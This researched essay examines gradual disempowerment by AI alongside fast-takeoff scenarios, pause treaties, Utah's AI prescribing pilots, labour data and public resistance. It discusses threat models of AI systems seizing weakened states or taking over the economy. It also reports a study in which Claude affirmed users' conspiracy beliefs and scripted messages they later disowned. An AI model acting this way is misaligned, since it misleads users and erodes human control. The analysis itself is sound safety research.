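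Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China, and that the two countries therefore probably need an agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed a coalition, led by both countries, that would limit the scale of AI training and verify that members complied. Axios' *First look* (July 2026) reported on the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which would delay superintelligence until 2040. Under this plan, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, stop development in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart it five years later.

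Gan asks how long a pause like this could last. Each side has to catch a cheating rival and restart before the rival gains too much, and the less time it has, the more inspection it takes to deter cheating. In Gan's example, once a country has less than 6.89 months to react, the burden of inspection outweighs the benefit of the pause. A cheating follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months after two years, because both countries keep adding chips. The time to react falls below 6.89 months in month 18.9.

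If the two sides also commit to the same verified safety research, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of inspection keeps the agreement worthwhile until month 31.8, where the example ends, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Real governments might value a pause very differently, but shrinking windows would be a problem for any agreement that let computing power grow.

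A pause that prevents a sudden takeover could create nearly ideal conditions for gradual disempowerment. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would preserve access to existing, safe uses of AI. If Plan A did the same in 2035, firms and ministries would have five years to replace people with AI as good as the best human experts. People would also have those five years to deal with gradual disempowerment, and a treaty body already monitoring the data centres could monitor other things too.

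### Losing influence after the takeoff

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* divides the problem into two phases. In Phase 1, people have to align AI, prevent catastrophic misuse and avoid a takeover. If they succeed, they then have to keep control, in Phase 2, of a world full of AI that is better than they are at almost everything. According to the paper, competition makes that hard even if each AI obeys its user. A fast takeoff can shorten Phase 1, but people who survive it still face Phase 2.

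People in a fast takeoff might begin Phase 2 in a better position than people in a slow one. Their ministries would still have trained officials, their unions would still have members, and they could still apply their laws without AI. They would also have superintelligent advisers from the start, which Davidson expects to make the problem manageable. But they would have had almost no practice living with such systems, and would have to write the rules for them while the economy was changing faster than ever before.

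A single winner would not face Phase 2 in this form, because competition would no longer force it to delegate. Its leaders might still delegate for convenience, and a long reign would give them plenty of time to do so, but they could stop without losing to a rival. Postponed gradual disempowerment therefore applies best if several powers survive the takeoff, or if the winner later shares its power again.

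The speed of growth affects how long the delay lasts. Suppose that AI steers 1 percent of the world's capital and people steer the other 99 percent. If the AI-steered part grows at a yearly rate a and the human-steered part at a lower rate h, AI will steer half after

years = ln 99 / ln[(1 + a)/(1 + h)].

The growth rates in the table are invented.

| Growth of AI-steered capital | Growth of human-steered capital | Years until AI steers half |
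|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 166 |
| 100% | 70% | 28 |
| 100% | 97% | 304 |

Multiplying both growth rates by ten turns a process that would outlast several generations into one that fits within a career. Faster growth alone doesn't shorten the process. In the bottom row, AI-steered capital has the same three-percentage-point lead as in the top row, but that lead matters much less when everything is doubling each year.

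Even 28 years is a long time compared with a takeoff. After three years in which AI-steered capital grew 100 percent a year and human-steered capital grew 70 percent, AI would steer only 1.6 percent of the total. Human-steered capital would also grow about three million-fold in those 28 years, which limits on land and energy would probably prevent. If people instead handed over a fifth of the capital they still steered each year, AI would steer half of all capital in just over three years, even if AI-steered capital grew no faster than the rest. So after a fast takeoff, most of the loss of control would probably come from people delegating what they already had. They could choose to delegate more slowly, provided that owners who kept control did not lose too much by doing so.

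### Quick takeoffs with millions of AI systems

A takeoff can also be both fast and diffuse, at least by ordinary standards of speed. In 2023 Alexander sketched several futures based on Davidson's compute-centred forecast, which estimates progress from the computing power available to train and run AI. In these futures, no single model leaps far ahead. People hand large parts of the economy to millions of AI assistants of roughly human ability, and the assistants improve until people are irrelevant. Alexander expected the crucial part to take three or four years, which he called fast but which counts as slow by the definition used here.

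In one of these futures, AI systems already run most of the economy by the time they turn out to be only mostly aligned. Their values differ enough from one another that they find it useful to keep markets, courts and governments. People end up somewhat like Native Americans in the United States today, poor and with little power, but protected by the same laws as everyone else. Kokotajlo gave something like this about a 5 percent chance of working.

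Alexander considered three reasons AI systems might leave people alone. The systems might have scruples. For a while, people could do enough damage to deter an attack, although this protection would weaken each year. And AI groups might fear that taking away human rights would set a precedent for taking away their own. But if only three to ten companies trained the underlying models, every copy of a model might share its values. The groups could then make treaties with one another as states do, and would have little need for laws that protect minorities.

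The sketches include a remedy that suits only a diffuse takeoff. A company or government could reward any misaligned AI that turned itself in, for instance with its own data centre. An AI that expected to take over the world would refuse, but one among millions, with little hope of winning alone, might accept. Kokotajlo worried more that people would not keep their promise.

People could see this coming and still fail to prevent it. Alexander compared them to Native leaders who understood the European threat but invited Europeans into their own wars, which forced their opponents to find European allies too. The United States might likewise put AI in a few key positions to gain an advantage over China, and China might do the same. None of this requires the AI systems to rebel at any point, though they might.

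Gradual disempowerment could also make that rebellion more likely to succeed. One of Kulveit's co-authors said this was a large part of the reason to study it, and compared the effect to that of a race between developers. A state that has lost its experienced officers and independent journalists is easier to overthrow, much as HIV makes ordinary infections deadly. In an invented example, an attempted takeover has to get past five independent checks. If each has a 50 percent chance of stopping it, the takeover succeeds about 3 percent of the time. If years of delegation have cut that chance to 20 percent, it succeeds about 33 percent of the time.

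In these mixed cases, asking which failure is more likely can mislead. An AI that seizes a weakened state has carried out a sudden takeover, but people might have prevented it years earlier by keeping human officers.

### How fast takeoff looked in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, researchers had direct evidence on whether AI was speeding up its own development, but the evidence was mixed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

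The speed-up estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other laboratories' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's investigators had found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the main conclusion.

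Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress when it published Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, in October. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, Decrypt reported that month. Yet on 29 November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI now does a lot of the work but progress would otherwise have slowed, or if the effect grew during the autumn. Neither would amount to the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic.

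Forecasters reacted strongly to METR's figures. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast, about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 percent chance. They now expected AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless there was a deliberate slowdown, and gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI capable of automating all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) adds that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) reports that Christiano, whose 2019 story made slow failure well known, warned that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months and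 called for a pause.

The 18-month takeoff in Gan's model fits the group's other published forecasts, whose medians run from 9 to 18 months, although these forecasts predate METR's findings. Their 90th percentiles run from 3.6 to 15.5 years, so every forecaster gives at least a 10 percent chance to a takeoff longer than 3.6 years. On the median forecasts, governments would complete only one or two annual budgets during the takeoff. Most of the institutional changes that Kulveit and colleagues describe would take longer than that, so a sudden takeover or a coup would be the more pressing danger.

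Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR had measured only the automation of AI research. Surpassing experts in every other field may require data that laboratories can't produce themselves, and METR's findings don't show how long this would take. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, had suggested in February that this kind of disagreement explains why some people expect human-level AI soon but aren't very worried. They think transforming the physical world will take a long time.

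If they are right, the takeoff could be fast inside the laboratories and slow everywhere else. AI companies might automate their own research in 2027, while hospitals, armies and tax offices spent the next decade adapting to systems that still lacked some human skills. Even with a fast takeoff in the laboratories, those institutions would have years to become dependent on AI.

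## Signs of lost influence and of public resistance in 2026

If institutions are already becoming dependent on AI, some sign of it should have appeared by the end of 2026. But gradual disempowerment looks much like ordinary automation at first, since both involve machines taking over work that people used to do. The difference, as in the example of the city that lets AI run its hospitals, is whether people can still overrule AI and take work back. Most of the available figures measure only how much people use AI.

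### What anyone measures

Kulveit and colleagues proposed economic measures, such as AI's share of GDP, its share of major corporate decisions and its unsupervised spending, and also wanted measures for culture and the state. For culture, researchers could estimate how much popular content AI creates and how common and deep people's relationships with AI are. For the state, they could track AI's role in courts, policymaking and the security forces, and check whether democratic procedures still affect what governments do.

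Hardly anyone seems to collect figures on how much work AI does. National accounts divide income mainly between labour and capital, with no separate category for AI. If an insurer replaces 20 clerks with an AI subscription, the accounts show lower wages at the insurer and higher revenue at a software company, but not how much work the AI did.

AI adoption is easier to count than lost influence. *The autonomy paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7 percent in 2023 to 20.2 percent in 2025 in countries with OECD data. But a firm that uses AI to tidy up emails counts the same as one that lets AI set prices. Google's estimate that people still steer or contribute to about 88 percent of its code changes is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues had in mind, though it covers only one kind of work at one company.

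AI's decisions are also hard to count. Tony Bader, the technology executive who wrote the World Economic Forum article, gives the example of a recruiter who chooses from a shortlist that AI has drawn up. Suppose 200 people apply, the AI picks five and the recruiter hires one. A survey of who makes decisions would count this one as the recruiter's, even though the AI narrowed the field by a factor of 40 and the recruiter by a factor of five. On a logarithmic scale, which lets the two steps be added, the AI did ln 40 / ln 200, or about 70 percent, of the narrowing.

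Even a complete set of these figures might not show whether people have lost influence, because AI could earn half of a country's income while voters stayed firmly in control. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. Of their proposed measures, the effectiveness of democratic procedures addresses this question most directly, but it is also one of the hardest to quantify.

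### Whether people keep their own judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure influence directly, though only in individual conversations. For *Who's in Charge?*, they analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

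They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into caring less about it, or write a public comment for them that misstates their view. Losing a skill does not count by itself, because people who navigate by GPS instead of the stars can still go where they want.

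A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. The stronger model also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written.

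| What the models found | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean about 76,000 cases. In some of the worst conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that a conspiracy was following them. In others, people sent romantic messages that Claude had scripted and later said things like "it wasn't me".

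The numbers could be too high or too low. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but a one-level error can turn a moderate case into a severe one. If the model wrongly rated just one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about 750 of the roughly 1,140 severe cases in the sample would be mistakes. But people who regret taking Claude's advice may never go back and say so, and Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low.

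They also looked at conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, especially after May 2025. The cause is unclear. New Claude models came out around then, but different people may also have started leaving ratings. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. This somewhat supports Davidson's story of 20 companies, in which most buyers come to prefer flattering AI, but a thumbs-up after one chat is weak evidence of what people would choose over years.

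Sharma and colleagues argue that these conversations can affect society through competition. They expect that before AI replaces people outright, people working with AI will compete against people working alone. For example, a newspaper's writers might let AI draft editorials that differ slightly from what they believe. If the paper outsells its rivals, it will spread opinions that nobody on its staff quite holds.

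The study gives this link little support so far. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1 percent in software development, which made up about 40 percent of use. Such potential was therefore rare in work where competitive pressure to use AI is strong.

The definition separates lost judgement from ordinary automation, since a person can lose a job or a skill without meeting the definition. But it leaves out most of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, because someone who understands the world and acts on their own values counts as empowered even if no employer needs them and no government listens to them.

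### Prescriptions without a doctor

Utah has set out stages for moving one decision, which acne treatment to prescribe, from doctors to AI. On 5 October 2026, the state began a pilot in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes the treatments. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the pilot lasts one year and sends severe or complex cases to a human doctor. Patients answer questions and scan their faces, and the AI chooses from a short list of skin treatments.

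ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes how physicians gradually step back.

| Patients | What physicians check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
| Up to the 500th | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a sample, and every case with a side effect or escalation | Not stated |

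ABC News reports that the final sample is 10 percent of prescriptions each month, while Becker's Hospital Review describes a weekly sample. To move to the next stage, the app must agree with physicians 95 percent of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

Data from a hundred patients can't prove that the app is safe. If 3 percent of patients suffered a serious adverse event, there would be about a 5 percent chance that none of the first 100 had one. After 500 patients without an event, the same reasoning makes a rate above 0.6 percent unlikely. That may be enough for acne creams, but poor reassurance for a drug that could kill.

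Checking only a sample also means that some mistakes can reach patients before physicians find them. Suppose the app writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes the same mistake in five of them. A 10 percent sample has about a 41 percent chance of including at least one of these mistakes in one month, and a 96 percent chance over six months. Physicians would probably find the fault within six months, but 30 patients might have received the wrong treatment by then.

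Utah's pilot of AI acne treatment is ordinary automation so far. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can adjust how a rule applies to a particular AI product only for a limited, supervised period, and the head of the agency that regulates the industry must also sign. Doctors still treat acne everywhere else, so Utah could end the pilot and send patients back to them. Going back would be much harder if medical schools had trained fewer dermatologists because they expected AI to do the work.

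The 95 percent agreement target could also become less informative. Physicians who see hundreds of reasonable prescriptions may start to assume that the next one is fine, and agreement would then rise even if the app had not improved.

An earlier pilot in Utah led to a dispute about who should make such decisions. In the pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic has renewed existing prescriptions since January 2026. A physician must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and physicians review about 10 percent after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, compared the pilot to giving a medical licence to something that isn't human. Bressman doesn't necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but wants it to meet standards comparable to those for doctors.

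The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), a panel of 11 doctors and physician assistants, learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. In April it urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board argued that renewing a prescription takes clinical judgement, because someone has to adjust the dose and watch for side effects and interactions with new drugs.

The Utah Office of AI Policy (2026) replied that a physician was still approving every renewal, and promised to involve the board more. It declined to suspend the pilot and said the system was operating safely, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The acne pilot began less than six months after the board's letter.

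Utah has also set stricter tests for Legion, another company whose AI handles prescription renewals. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the AI to agree with physicians on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. The state can therefore still set conditions and vary them by product.

The dispute is a better sign of lost influence than the prescriptions, because clinicians with relevant expertise objected and the state continued without the suspension they wanted. But the officials who overruled them were human and could change their minds. Influence over prescribing moved from clinicians towards officials, and partly to AI, without humanity as a whole losing control.

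### Lost jobs and new supervisors

Far more people work in call centres than take part in Utah's pilots. In October, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that call centre employment had fallen 5.3 percent from its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

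The decline isn't uniform. The Straits Times reported in November that, according to the Philippine industry association, call centres and related businesses there added about 60,000 workers in 2025. Companies may be moving work to lower-wage countries while automating some of it.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with more than a million layoffs in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimated that construction work tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend, though many of those jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

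Layoff announcements are an imperfect guide to AI's effect on jobs. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway or, as Drago and Laine expect, stop hiring junior staff without announcing it.

Labour's share of national income would reflect lower wages and hiring as well as layoffs. The AI layoffs in Goldman's count are too few to change it much, since they would amount to roughly one in 800 American workers even if none of those people had found other work. A large fall in the share would be more worrying, but it could have other causes, such as weaker unions. A stable share wouldn't prove that workers were safe either, because in Korinek and Suh's model wages can rise shortly before they collapse.

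None of these labour figures distinguishes gradual disempowerment from ordinary automation. A call-centre worker who loses a job to a chatbot still has a vote, and the company could probably rehire people if the chatbot failed. Stronger evidence of disempowerment would be a government cutting schools or ignoring unemployed voters because it no longer needed people's work.

Changes inside jobs are more revealing. For *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. They interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025, according to MIT Sloan. Where companies used generative AI, workers tended to do less of a task themselves and spend more time supervising it. A customer service worker might watch a chatbot's conversation with a customer instead of talking to the customer.

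Earlier automation also turned workers into supervisors. Pilots began supervising autopilots in the 1950s, and machinists went from guiding a mill by hand to overseeing one that followed a computer program. Neither group lost control of society as a result. Armstrong and Shah found that AI had no consistent effect on the skills workers need. Some AI tools were meant to let people with less training do a job, while others required as much expertise as before, or more.

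One use they describe comes closer to lost influence. Some tasks require an employee to combine advice from several experts, and companies have tried using AI to predict that advice from the experts' past work. If the AI can guess a safety engineer's opinion of a new design from old reports, the manager may stop asking the engineer. The engineer then loses the chance to notice a danger that none of the old reports mentions.

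Supervision can also become a formality. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in an August 2026 position paper that repeated requests for approval may make people less attentive, and that long periods of automation may erode the skills they need to supervise, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026). These are reasons to test supervisors occasionally with cases that contain a known error. If they catch fewer of these errors each year, their approval is becoming a weaker safeguard, even if they still sign every decision.

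Armstrong and Shah emphasise that employers have a lot of choice over how they use AI. Companies facing similar problems used it differently, which is evidence against the idea that competition already forces them all to hand decisions to AI in the same way. But their interviews ended in 2025, when many projects were still at an early stage, and a company can use AI differently and stay competitive as long as AI gives its rivals only a small advantage. Where employers have a choice, workers may lose influence to their managers while people remain in charge of the company.

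### The missing resistance

People may also fight back, and Jedlička objects that the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh leave this out. In those scenarios, voters lose power as they lose jobs, and then lose more protections because they have less power, but angry voters never reverse the process.

People respond to what they believe AI is doing, whether or not they are right. Workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if their employer would have cut the jobs anyway. Goldman's count could therefore matter politically even if companies have exaggerated AI's part in the layoffs.

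Jedlička points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. Those movements had little lasting effect on the technology. But many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI.

Some people may also take AI's side. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs depend on the industry, opposed by people who have lost work or independence to it. Children who grow up with AI companions might become attached to them, or might resent being told what to do. Countries will probably respond differently too, since the European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, while China's Communist Party can control both companies and public debate. These differences make a single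 path to permanent disempowerment everywhere less likely, though competition between countries could still reduce them.

Fear of AI might change society before the most powerful AI exists. Jedlička calls this a *social singularity*, the point at which people react strongly enough to an expected breakthrough to redirect the technology. A prediction of disempowerment could then help prevent it by prompting people to act against it.

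Jedlička's criticism is a little unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider how society might correct itself, but they argue that this may fail, partly because AI surveillance and automated police and military forces could weaken protest. Jedlička's stronger point is that people may resist long before governments have such forces. In 2026, police officers and soldiers are still human and can refuse orders.

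A simple model shows why timing matters. Let D be the share of important decisions that people have delegated to AI. Suppose D would grow by 10 percent a year without resistance, and that resistance reduces this growth rate:

yearly growth of D = 10% − 50% × D × (1 − D).

As D rises, people have more reason to resist but less power to do so, because 1 − D falls. All the numbers are invented.

| Share delegated | Effect of resistance | Yearly growth of D |
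|---|---|---|
| 10% | −4.5% | +5.5% |
| 20% | −8% | +2% |
| 40% | −12% | −2% |
| 60% | −12% | −2% |
| 80% | −8% | +2% |
| 90% | −4.5% | +5.5% |

Delegation settles at about 28 percent if people start resisting early, but they can no longer stop it if it passes about 72 percent before they organise. Resistance never cuts growth by more than 12.5 percentage points, so it could not stop delegation at any level if delegation would otherwise grow faster than that. A slow spread of AI gives resistance a better chance, so the extra years of a slow takeoff may not make gradual disempowerment more likely.

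Jedlička is careful about what history can show. Governments may suppress a revolt and entrench the system it opposed. Society could also spend years on the path that Kulveit and colleagues describe before unrest suddenly interrupts it. Jedlička gives reasons to expect resistance but doesn't estimate how strong it would be or when it would come.

### Votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 states, by CNBC's count. They went against the industry in nearly every one, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, Capital B reported.

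These votes show that people can still organise against a rich industry and win, so a scenario in which society never pushes back already looks wrong. But opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, as they might have done about an aluminium smelter. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether voters want humans, rather than AI, to approve loans, write laws or command soldiers.

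Local limits also do little to change who makes those decisions. A hospital in a town that bans data centres can still use AI that runs in another state, and a company that can't build in one county can look for land in the next. If enough places refused, computing power would become scarcer and more expensive, and firms might delegate less to AI. How much less would depend on the price increase, since an AI that saves a company millions would remain attractive even if its electricity cost twice as much.

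In an AP-NORC poll published in October as *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said too slowly. That could support a national coalition for stricter rules. But people can want slower progress because they fear losing their jobs, being deceived by fake videos or being killed by a superintelligence, and each fear calls for different laws. An opinion poll also doesn't show what people would give up, such as cheaper medical care, to keep humans in charge.

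Resistance that leads to rules about decisions, such as a union contract that limits how a studio uses AI or a law that lets a patient insist on a human doctor, changes who makes those decisions. Utah's medical board sought something similar when it tried to suspend the renewal pilot, but it did not get the suspension. Voters elsewhere succeeded in restricting where companies could build.
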